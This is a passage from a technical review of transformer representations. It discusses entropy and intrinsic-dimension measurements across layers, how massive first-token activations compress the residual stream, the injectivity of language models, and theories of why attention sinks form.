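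Prompt entropy responds differently to damaged text, rising when the tokens are random. Findings about how intrinsic dimension changes during training also differ. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that its average over all layers rises early in training and later declines, while Cheng and colleagues found that it grows at every layer of Pythia during training. Razzhigaev's group also studied Pythia, but used tokens from anywhere in the text, whereas Cheng's group used only last tokens.

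### The same formula can give opposite curves

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) computed entropy and intrinsic dimension on the same vectors, taken from the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell again in the later ones, and the estimated dimension followed almost the same curve. These results rule out the difference between the two measures as the main reason for the conflict.

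This is nearly the reverse of the compression valley, even though the entropy formulas differ only in centring. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference either, because both sets of results include Pythia.

| Measure | Vectors | Shape from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | all tokens of one prompt, raw, not centred | high, low, high |
| Anisotropy | tokens pooled from Wikipedia text, centred | low, high, low |
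| Intrinsic dimension, protein and image models | average of each sequence, taken after normalisation | early peak, lower middle, usually a later rise |
| Intrinsic dimension, language models | last token of each text, raw | peak in the early-middle or middle layers, often a second one late |
| Entropy between texts | last token of each text, raw, centred | rises early, falls late |

The most important difference is probably which vectors go into the calculation. If all the tokens in a prompt have the same vector, and the vectors of 100 such prompts are at right angles to each other, the entropy within each prompt is zero, but the entropy across the 100 last tokens is 6.6 bits, the maximum. A model could therefore make the tokens within each prompt more alike while moving the prompts farther apart.

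There is some evidence that Llama does this. Schulte and Rügamer measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and found that it hardly changed across the layers between the last tokens of different prompts. They cite a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, which found that the cosine similarity between tokens of the same prompt increased with depth. One very long vector can't produce this increase, because the measure ignores length, so some of the convergence within a prompt may be real.

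Skean and colleagues argue that the two kinds of spread go together. They present a theorem that very low prompt entropy also limits dataset entropy, which they compute from one average vector per prompt. The theorem assumes that every token's vector has length one, which is far from true of a residual stream with massive activations. The proof in the February 2025 version also leaves out the division by total squared size that is part of their own definition of entropy. If we put it back, the lengths of the average vectors cancel. Their directions are random in both cases the theorem compares, so the dataset entropy is the same in both. Low entropy within prompts thus gives us no reason to expect low entropy between them.

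Measurements can also disagree because of vector length. In the seven models studied in *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), vectors grow ten to a hundred times longer with depth. If all vectors grow by the same factor, entropy, anisotropy and TwoNN don't change, because each uses only ratios. But it does matter if some vectors in the set are much longer than others. The tokens of a single prompt include the first token, whose massive activations make its vector much longer than the rest, while a set of last tokens from long prompts contains no first tokens.

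This problem remains after averaging the tokens of each prompt. The first token's vector in Llama 2 7B has a length of about 2,970, so an average over 100 tokens still contains a component of length about 30 that is nearly the same in every prompt. Subtracting the average over all prompts removes most of this component. Valeriani and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging vectors taken after a normalisation step.

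Centring, which subtracts the average vector, can greatly change the level of the entropy curve. In Pythia 6.9B, the last-token vectors of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. If these vectors are about equally long, at least 80% of their total squared length lies along one shared direction, and centring removes that part. The effect is smaller for Llama and Mistral, where the similarity is about 0.2. But these similarities are fairly constant across layers, so centring seems more likely to raise the whole curve than to turn a valley into a hill.

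Entropy depends on all the vectors at once, while intrinsic dimension depends on each point's close neighbours. Adding one enormous vector to a set of 10,000 can drop the entropy almost to zero, but it hardly changes the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension, which gains just one more ratio to average. Conversely, points along a single curve that winds through 100 directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an entropy of up to 6.6 bits. The two measures happen to agree on sets of last tokens, but we shouldn't expect them to agree on the tokens of one prompt.

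### What the dimension estimates can show

Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension in the mathematical sense. They prove that true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers. The proof relies on each layer stretching distances by at most some fixed factor, which holds for attention as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. Such a map can bend or flatten a set of points but can't raise its dimension, just as stretching a line can't turn it into a surface.

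A language model's vocabulary is finite, so we could in principle number all possible prompts. At every layer the model maps these prompts to separate points, and a numbered list of points has dimension zero.

The estimates also tend to be too low. When Schulte and Rügamer tested the estimators on 5,000 artificial points of known dimension, the shortfall grew quickly as the true dimension increased.

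The peaks can still be informative. For example, a strip 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide has dimension 2, but a few hundred points scattered over it look like a line, and an estimator will give a number near 1. Stretching the strip to a width of 1 metre raises the estimate to about 2, although the true dimension hasn't changed. A layer that enlarges small differences between texts could raise the estimate in the same way. Schulte and Rügamer similarly propose that the profiles reflect how the variation between texts spreads over different directions, which entropy measures more directly.

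Their explanation of the rise is less convincing. They observe that vector lengths and the distances between neighbours both grow with depth. But doubling the length of every vector would double all the distances and leave the ratios in the TwoNN formula unchanged. The growth must therefore be uneven, with some directions expanding more than others, which fits the rise in entropy in the early layers.

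### Low entropy does not mean lost information

Whether a model counts as compressed depends on the formula used to measure compression. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines a measure based on the logarithms of the variances along all directions, in which smaller variances mean more compression. A direction with a variance of 0.5 adds 0.35 to the score, while a direction with a variance of one millionth adds 6.9. Thousands of directions that contain little but noise can therefore make a model look highly compressed.

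Across 18 models, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with model size but only 0.45 with overall ability. One of Zang and colleagues' proposed replacements weights each logarithm by its variance and has a correlation of 0.92 with ability. They call it a compression metric too, but it is essentially the matrix-based entropy. A high value means that the vectors are spread out, which Skean's group would describe as a lack of compression.

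The valley's shape is another reason not to equate entropy with information about the prompt. Each layer works only from the previous layer's vectors, so if two prompts had identical vectors at layer 15, they would have identical vectors at every later layer, and the model would predict the same next token for both. Later layers therefore could not recover any information lost in the valley, but entropy rises again after it, so entropy must measure something else.

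Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, where "injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. They showed that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because all the model's operations are smooth in a strong sense, this distance is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding a single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and one way to do this is to set an attention head to attend to the first position where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability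 of giving both prompts the same final vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

The result also applies to the middle layers. If two prompts had the same full set of vectors at a middle layer, they would have the same final vector, which the theorem rules out. So even where compression is strongest, the vectors together identify the prompt.

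The theorem doesn't cover models that round their numbers coarsely to save memory, or models with activation functions that have sharp corners, such as OPT. Two tokens with identical starting vectors would also be indistinguishable. Because real computers always round to some extent, Nikolaou and colleagues tested six language models on billions of pairs of prompts. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances were far above their threshold of one millionth. In GPT-2 Small, the distances grew with depth.

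Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered exact prompts from a model's internal vectors. Their method needs the vectors for all positions at one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so a program can try tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces it. The program then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on to the end of the prompt. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 3.2 million trials, and a guided search usually needs fewer. The theorem implies that the last token's vector alone would be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

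A prompt can be recoverable even when the network can't use what is in it. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which can't do anything useful with its input. A trained model could also keep a detail as a difference so small that later layers don't use it. The bottleneck explanation could therefore still be right in a weaker form, with the middle layers making some details harder to use and others easier. Measuring entropy can't show whether this is true, because entropy depends only on how the vectors spread out, not on which details they encode.

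## The proof that one very large vector lowers entropy, and how well it fits real models

One very long vector can bring a prompt's entropy close to zero even when the other tokens' vectors stay as different from each other as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proved that this must happen once the vector is long enough, and calculated how low the entropy has to go. The theorem covers only compression, so the evidence for a link to attention sinks comes from measurements.

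### The theorem and its proof

Take the vectors of a prompt's $T$ tokens at some layer, with $x_0$ for the first token and $x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$ for the rest. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and define three numbers:

$$M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

$M$ is the squared length of the first vector and $R$ is the total for all the others. The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 if the other vectors are all at right angles to the first, and 1 if they all lie on the same line as it. The theorem gives a lower limit for the largest squared singular value:

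$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

For any unit vector $v$, $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared components of the rows of $X$ along $v$. Its largest possible value is $\sigma_1^2$, so any choice of $v$ gives a lower bound on $\sigma_1^2$. The proof uses the direction of the first token, $v = x_0 / \lVert x_0 \rVert$. The first row's component along $v$ is $\lVert x_0 \rVert$, and every other row's is $\lVert x_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$. The squares of these components add up to $M + \alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

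The squared singular values add up to $M + R$. Dividing by this total and writing $c = M/R$ gives a lower limit for the anisotropy:

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R} = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1} = p$$

The entropy limit follows from asking how high the entropy could be when the top direction has a given share. It is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other $r - 1$ directions, where $r$ is the number of directions that the rows span. Hence

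$$H(X) \le p\log\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log\frac{r-1}{1-p}$$

This last step replaces the true share $p_1$ with $p$, which may be smaller. The replacement is safe only if $p$ is at least $1/r$, because the right-hand side rises with the top share until that share reaches $1/r$, where all directions are equal, and then falls. If $p$ is below $1/r$, using it could lower the limit instead of raising it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't state this condition, but a massive first vector easily meets it.

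Suppose that the rows span 100 directions and that the other vectors are all at right angles to the first, so $r = 100$ and $\alpha = 0$:

| $c = M/R$ | $p$ | highest possible entropy, in nats | in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/99 (100 equally long vectors) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.99 | 4.31 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In a prompt of 100 tokens, $c = 9$ means that the first vector is about 30 times as long as each of the others, and $c = 1{,}000$ means that it is about 315 times as long.

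### Longer prompts and several massive tokens

$R$ grows with every token in the prompt, while $M$ stays the same, so the same massive vector should compress a long prompt less than a short one. Results in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) fit this well. In Pythia 160M, the top direction's share fell from 87.6% with 128-token chunks of text to 66.6% with 512-token chunks and 33.0% with 2,049-token chunks.

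The first figure implies that $c$ is about 7.1. If $c$ is inversely proportional to chunk length, the formula predicts 64% for the medium chunks and 31% for the long ones, close to the measured values. So the depth of a compression valley depends partly on the length of the test prompts.

The theorem is stated for one massive row, but some models, such as Llama 2 7B, have more than one. Suppose two rows are equally massive and the rest are negligible, so that $c = 1$. If the two are at right angles, $p$ is only 0.5. If they have a cosine similarity of 0.99, then $\alpha$ is 0.98 and $p$ is 0.99, so one direction still dominates.

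Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B is close to the second case. The vectors of tokens with massive activations point in different directions before the block that creates those activations, but afterwards their cosine similarities approach 1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that, in general, when a few rows are massive, most of the squared length lies in at most as many directions as there are massive rows.

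### Entropy, sinks and vector length in real models

The theorem matters for real models only if $c$ is large in them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They recorded the entropy, the sink rate of the BOS token and the length of its vector at every layer.

The three curves changed together. In the first few layers, usually by layer 5, the BOS vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, the entropy dropped below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. The jump came at the same layer for every prompt (layer 5 in Pythia 410M), while the sink rate varied with the content. Results were very similar on 5,000 examples each of code, web text and harder mathematics.

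Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B also fit the pattern, but the researchers tested each on only one GSM8K prompt. This is a bigger weakness for the sink rate than for the BOS vector, because the BOS vector barely depends on the prompt.

To measure how closely the curves move together, the researchers put each one on a common scale and correlated the changes from one layer to the next:

| Change in BOS vector length, compared with | average correlation | standard deviation across models |
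|---|---|---|
| change in entropy at the same layer | −0.9 | 0.18 |
| change in sink rate one layer later | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Llama 3 8B is an extreme exception. Its BOS vector is very long in almost all layers, so its length hardly changes between layers, leaving little variation to correlate. The researchers say this weakens the overall correlation and increases the spread.

Most of these curves are flat apart from one or two jumps, so the correlations mainly measure whether the jumps occur at the same place. The −0.9 is also partly a mathematical consequence of how entropy is computed, because the BOS vector is one of the rows that determine the entropy, and a big enough jump in its length has to lower the entropy. No theorem connects the vector's length to the sink rate, so the 0.58 is purely empirical. It is also a much weaker correlation, corresponding to about a third of the variance.

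Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then compared the limits with measured values in Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 texts. The limits were loose in the early layers, which have no massive vector, but almost exact in layers 5 to 15, where the largest singular value nearly equalled the length of the BOS vector. Llama 3 8B gave similar results in its middle layers. Setting $\alpha$ to zero in the formulas made little difference, so nearly all the compression comes from the length of the BOS vector rather than from other tokens lining up with it.

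When $c$ is 1,000, the limit and the true entropy are both within 0.02 bits of zero, so they would almost coincide on any graph with a scale of several bits. Their close match is therefore less significant than the finding that $c$ is so large.

### When the pattern appears in training

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the measurements on saved copies of Pythia 410M, 6.9B and 12B from nine points in training, between step 1 and step 143,000. Long BOS vectors, low entropy and sinks all appeared at around step 1,000 and continued to occur together after that. The test again used a single prompt, a GSM8K problem.

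Models therefore learn this pattern early. Delisle and Tan found that the top direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of trained Pythia 160M, but no more than about 5% in any layer of three untrained copies.

But the checkpoints can't show whether massive activations or sinks developed first, because both appeared between the first checkpoint, at step 1, and the second, at step 1,000.

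### Gemma 7B, GPT OSS and other variants

Gemma 7B reaches a large $c$ differently. Its vectors, including the BOS vector, are already very long when they enter the first layer. The early layers shorten all the others rather than lengthening the BOS vector, and the late layers lengthen the others again. This fits the theorem, because only the ratio of $M$ to $R$ matters. A search for sudden growth in the first token's vector would therefore miss the effect in Gemma 7B.

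The GPT OSS models show that sinks and compression needn't follow the same pattern across layers. Each attention head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which lets the head put weight on no token. The models still develop a massive BOS vector and low entropy. In GPT OSS 20B, however, the BOS token's sink rate rises and falls from layer to layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this is because half the layers let each token attend only to nearby tokens, which often puts the BOS token out of reach.

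Some evidence also comes from Evo, a model trained on DNA rather than language. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Evo's largest vectors grow sharply at layer 11 and that the spread over directions narrows at the same layer.

A more serious exception is that sinks sometimes form before the massive activation. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer at which at least half of the heads had a sink at the first token. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others, but the massive activation appeared at layer 6 for both groups. The sinks in the first group therefore formed three layers too early to depend on it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had concluded that models don't attend to the BOS token until the massive activation emerges, but they did not test Qwen3.

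Yang and Song also tested whether the spread of the token vectors could predict when a sink would form. They compared prompts within the same model and at the same layer, so differences in depth could not explain the predictions. Using current attention, they predicted a sink in the next layer with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is perfect. Adding five summaries of the singular values, including entropy, and their changes between nearby layers raised this to 0.913. Simple measures of how large and concentrated the activations were accounted for only part of the improvement.

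In the strictest comparison, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink and absent four layers before it. The signal was weaker on new prompts, where the estimate for Qwen3 was no longer clearly above zero. If this result holds up, sinks are related to how all the tokens' vectors are arranged, not just to the length of one vector.

### Attention does not enter the theorem

The matrix in the theorem contains only residual-stream vectors. Lengthening one of them can drastically lower the matrix's entropy without changing any attention weight in the next block, because RMSNorm removes the extra length before the block computes attention.

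Massive activations change the vector's direction, and they can affect attention only through that change. With the average values for Llama 2 7B, the first token's normalised vector has about 55 in one channel, −33 in another and around 0.004 in a typical remaining channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe such vectors as sparse and nearly constant, meaning that they are almost the same whichever token they come from. An attention head can learn to respond to a constant vector, but whether it does depends on its learned matrices, which the theorem does not cover. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the connection between massive activations and attention by removing the activations from trained models.

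We can also infer almost nothing from low entropy about the tokens other than the first. Suppose that $c$ is 1,000 and the other 99 vectors are at right angles to the first. If they are also at right angles to each other and equally long, the entropy is 0.018 bits. If they all lie along one line, it is 0.011 bits. Without the first vector, the entropy would be 6.6 bits in the first case and 0 in the second.

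### What remains without the first token

The obvious check is to leave out the first token and measure again. Delisle and Tan did this with vectors from the middle layer of several models, using 128 passages from Wikipedia:

| Top direction's share of the variance | all tokens | without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
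| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The dominance disappears almost completely in GPT-2 and in Llama 3.1 8B with its usual BOS token, but it hardly changes in Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Gemma 2 2B it falls to 14.9%, but only when all special tokens are left out as well.

The models in which dominance persists probably have other massive tokens. First positions make up about 1.3% of the tokens in these passages. In a separate sample, Delisle and Tan classed 1.4% of GPT-2's vectors as unusually long, or about one per passage. They classed 1.9% as unusually long in Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9% in Pythia 1.4B, so many passages must contain more than one such vector. In a related model, Qwen3 8B, leaving out the longest 0.8% of vectors at layer 7 reduced the top direction's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At least in that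 model, the dominance comes from a few very long vectors, not from a direction that all tokens share.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the result depends on whether the text begins with a BOS token. With one, the first position accounts for nearly all the dominance. Without one, dropping the first position still leaves 91.3%, so other positions must have massive vectors too.

These figures measure something slightly different from the anisotropy in the theorem, because Delisle and Tan pooled tokens from all the passages and subtracted the average vector. Subtracting the average hardly affects the massive vectors, which are only about 1 in 75 tokens. But it removes any direction that the ordinary tokens share, so the 2.9% for Llama might be considerably higher without this step. Pooling matters too, because tokens could be similar within each passage but look well spread across all 128. The table shows where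 the dominant direction comes from, but not how varied the remaining tokens of a single prompt are.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the spread of ordinary tokens on a larger scale. They collected 10 million vectors from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, subtracted the average and discarded the rare vectors with extreme lengths. They computed the effective rank, which converts an entropy into a number of directions, and for the residual stream it was about 90% of the maximum. Ordinary tokens therefore use nearly all the directions in a layer where the full matrix for one prompt has almost collapsed onto a single direction.

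Part of this contrast arises because Wang and colleagues calculated shares from the singular values themselves, not their squares, which gives large values less weight. For 100 vectors at right angles to each other, with one 100 times as long as each of the others, the effective rank is 1.1 using squared values and about 20 using unsquared values.

### After normalisation, the theorem no longer forces compression

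Each block reads the rows after RMSNorm has given them all the length $\sqrt{d}$. $M$ is then $d$, $R$ is $(T-1)d$, and the lower limit for the top direction's share becomes

$$p = \frac{1 + (T-1)\alpha}{T}$$

If the other tokens are at right angles to the first, $p$ is $1/T$ and the entropy can reach the maximum for $T$ vectors. With 100 tokens and a typical cosine similarity of 0.2 to the first token, the limit is 6.59 bits, against a maximum of 6.64. For the limit to fall to 1.13 bits, as it does in the raw stream when $c = 9$, the typical cosine similarity would have to be about 0.95.

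Because RMSNorm gives every row the same length, the massive vector's length, which causes nearly all the compression in the residual stream, does not compress the next block's input. This is an inference from the formulas, and it leaves out the learned scale that real models apply to each coordinate after RMSNorm, which can make the row lengths unequal again. A derivation in *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) assumes that the normalised vectors are about equally long for every token except the sink.

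The available measurements support the inference, though none tests it directly at every block. Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the inputs to the blocks. Delisle and Tan found that the top direction's share in Pythia 160M fell from 64.0% to 6.0% across the final normalisation, the step just before the model predicts the next token. However, they measured this drop at the end of the network, not in the middle layers, where the valley is deepest. Pythia's normalisation also differs slightly from RMSNorm because it first subtracts the average across a vector's coordinates.

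Shin and colleagues measured the alignment itself in the normalised vectors of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B by comparing the first token with the next ten. The cosine similarity dropped sharply right after the layer where the sink forms (layer 4 in Llama 2 13B and layer 2 in Mistral 7B), then tended to rise until the end of the network. The first token's direction barely changed after that layer, so the other tokens were moving towards it. Similarity among the other tokens had no consistent trend.

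If these similarities drop close to zero, and not far below it, then the tokens are least aligned with the sink when the entropy of the residual stream collapses. Any compression that alignment causes in the blocks' inputs would then build up gradually and be greatest in the late layers, where that entropy is recovering.

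## Theoretical arguments for why attention heads need a sink

The compression theorem doesn't explain why so many heads attend to the token with the longest vector. Most proposed explanations start from the softmax constraint, because a head that can't turn its attention off can still direct that attention to a token where it does little harm.

### Heads with nothing to add

Some heads have a narrow function. Barbero and colleagues studied one in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. In their example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream by default and a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe.

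This is the no-op argument, named after the computer instruction that does nothing. Su and colleagues credit Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort's *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) with first reporting the pattern behind it, which is that the tokens that received the most attention in BERT and in image models had value outputs near zero.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that such a sink works as a gate. Number the sink 0 and suppose that its value vector is zero. The head's output for token $t$ is then

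$$o_t = (1 - A_{t0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde A_{tj} v_j, \qquad 1 - A_{t0} = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 1} \exp(s_{tj})}{\exp(s_{t0}) + \sum_{j \ge 1} \exp(s_{tj})}$$

where $\tilde A_{tj}$ is the weight that token $j$ would have if the sink were absent. The factor $1 - A_{t0}$ scales the whole output up or down, and it depends on how well the query matches the ordinary tokens.

Suppose a head can attend to the sink, which has a score of 6, and to three ordinary tokens, whose value vectors have length 10 and are at right angles to each other. If the query matches none of the ordinary tokens, all three have a score of 0, and if it matches one, that token has a score of 10.

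| | weight on the sink | output length with the sink | output length without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| no match | 0.993 | 0.04 | 5.8 |
| one match | 0.018 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The sink hardly affects the output when there is a match, but it almost silences the head when there is none.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how short the sink's value vector has to be. If the sink receives at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the attention, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

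$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

The other tokens together contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so they can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution. If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the other tokens' value vectors have length 10, and the output has length below 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.63.

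They also trained a single head on random vectors to output zero for those on one side of a dividing plane and copy the rest. In their runs, training always produced a sink with a value vector near zero, even though a head could in principle output zero by making several ordinary values cancel.

The sink's value vector is small, but its direction also matters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much each token contributes to a head's output along that output's final direction. They found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and concluded that sinks actively suppress information rather than passively absorb attention.

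This fits the no-op argument quite well. Suppose a sink takes 90% of the attention, and the other 10% goes to ordinary tokens whose value vectors all have length 1 and point the same way. A sink value vector of length 1/9 (about 0.11) in the opposite direction cancels their contribution exactly. This is also the greatest length that Fesser and colleagues' inequality allows for an output of zero. A small value vector in the opposite direction therefore suppresses the head's output better than a value of exactly zero, which would leave an output of length 0.1.

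A strong sink can also add nearly the same vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues describe these as "broadcast" sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary length. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, they found broadcast sinks mostly in deeper layers, and sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length mostly in the early and middle layers. Setting the short value vectors to zero changed the model's final vectors very little. The final vectors were disrupted when the short value vectors were replaced with ordinary ones, or when the broadcast sinks' contribution was removed.

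Attention weights alone can't show that a head is idle. But a BOS token in a language model can broadcast less, since its vector is the same for every text.

### How a sink grows during training

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Bigram-Backcopy, a small task in which a head is useful only some of the time. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character is sampled according to how often characters follow each other in Shakespeare. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger.

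They trained a transformer with one head and one feed-forward block. The two divided the work between them:

- When the researchers removed the head, the model copied worse than a random guesser but predicted the other characters as well as before.
- When they removed the feed-forward block, predictions of the other characters became almost random, while copying stayed well above chance.

Guo and colleagues call the head active when it is at a trigger character and attends to the preceding character. They call it dormant at other characters, where it attends to BOS, which has the smallest value vector.

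Both errors were close to zero after about 1,000 training steps, but BOS's attention score kept rising until about step 100,000, and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this by mutual reinforcement. As BOS's value vector shrinks, a dormant head does less harm by attending to BOS, and as BOS receives more attention, training more strongly reduces any part of its value vector that hurts predictions.

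Their theorem describes each half of this loop in a simplified model. Let $\alpha$ be BOS's attention score at the dormant characters, with all other scores at zero, and let $\beta$ be its value vector:

- If $\beta$ stays fixed with all its entries equal, $\alpha$ grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$. BOS's weight relative to any other token is $e^\alpha$, so it grows like $\sqrt{t}$, and a hundred times more training makes it ten times larger.
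- If $\alpha$ stays fixed at a large value, $\beta$ moves towards a vector whose entries are all equal. Such a vector raises the score of every possible next character by the same amount and so changes no prediction. From a random start, this leaves about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or an eighth, of the original length.

The analysis assumes that the feed-forward block already predicts ordinary characters perfectly and that the head has learned where to copy from. It leaves out normalisation and treats each character's count as the same in every text.

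When both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can change, the theorem doesn't require a sink. Every value of $\alpha$ has a matching $\beta$ that gives the lowest possible loss, because BOS's value vector can cancel whatever the other characters contribute. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that trained models still end up with a large $\alpha$. The theorem and trained models may differ because the theorem assumes fixed character counts. In real texts the counts vary, so no single value vector can cancel the other characters' contributions in every text, whereas a very high weight on BOS works for all of them.

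They also tested the theory by training the model with attention based on ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. This model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps and formed no sink. In a three-layer version, BOS also developed a very long residual-stream vector when they trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the long vector disappeared but the sink remained, so a sink doesn't need massive activations, at least in this small model.

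Guo and colleagues give evidence from a real language model, Llama 2 7B, using head 25 in layer 16 (counting from zero). This head attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text, but to many different tokens on computer code from GitHub. Removing it made the model's predictions clearly worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia text.

They then examined saved checkpoints of OLMo 7B, using the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the full stop soon received more than 90% of the attention. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the first token's lead in attention score grew while its value vectors shrank. By the end, very different query tokens gave the first token nearly the same score, as the theory predicts. The researchers consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models inconclusive.

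The timing is consistent with mutual reinforcement, but it was observed in one layer on one prompt, and two quantities can change together without causing each other to change. The Llama 2 head is stronger evidence for the active-dormant part of the theory, because the researchers removed the head and measured the effect on both kinds of text.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Attention mixes tokens by averaging them. In a transformer without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Barbero and colleagues call the general problem over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it.

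They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$'s starting vector can alter token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers. Their theorem sets an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar A^{(L)} \bar A^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar A^{(1)}$$

A path starts at token $i$, moves to another token or stays on the same one at each layer, and ends at token $j$. Each factor $\bar A$ is the total attention weight of all $H$ heads for that step, plus $1/H$ if the path stays on the same token. $C$ is the most that any layer can magnify a change.

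Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and a change to token 2 spreads to token 4, the last of four tokens. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the sum over paths is 0.77. If every token after the first puts 90% of its attention on token 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens it can see, the sum is 0.07. The sum falls because token 1 can't receive anything from token 2, so attention to token 1 doesn't pass the change on.

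The limit may be far above the real sensitivity, since $C^L$ can be very large in a deep model. The derivation also ignores normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them. It shows how sinks could reduce mixing, but not how much mixing a real model would have without them.

Barbero and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 7B by replacing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and recording how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. Without the BOS token, the change spread much more and the attention patterns became smoother.

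But leaving out BOS can damage a model in other ways. In small models of about 120 million parameters that Barbero and colleagues trained themselves, the effect was severe:

| Training | Test text | sink rate | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no BOS at the start | ordinary text | 65% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS, then text | 91% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | text without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A loss of 7.56 means that the model has more or less stopped working, so the Gemma test shows only that a model trained with a sink depends on it. In the first two rows, a stronger sink barely improved prediction.

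#### Context length and model size

If sinks prevent over-mixing, they should be stronger in models that train on longer texts, because more tokens can mix. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training sequences. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with sequence length and then levelled off, while the models' losses stayed similar.

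This result matches the prediction, but other accounts can explain it too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks bias individual heads towards nearby tokens, which would matter little when all tokens are nearby. The result also shows that a model can do well on short texts with almost no sinks.

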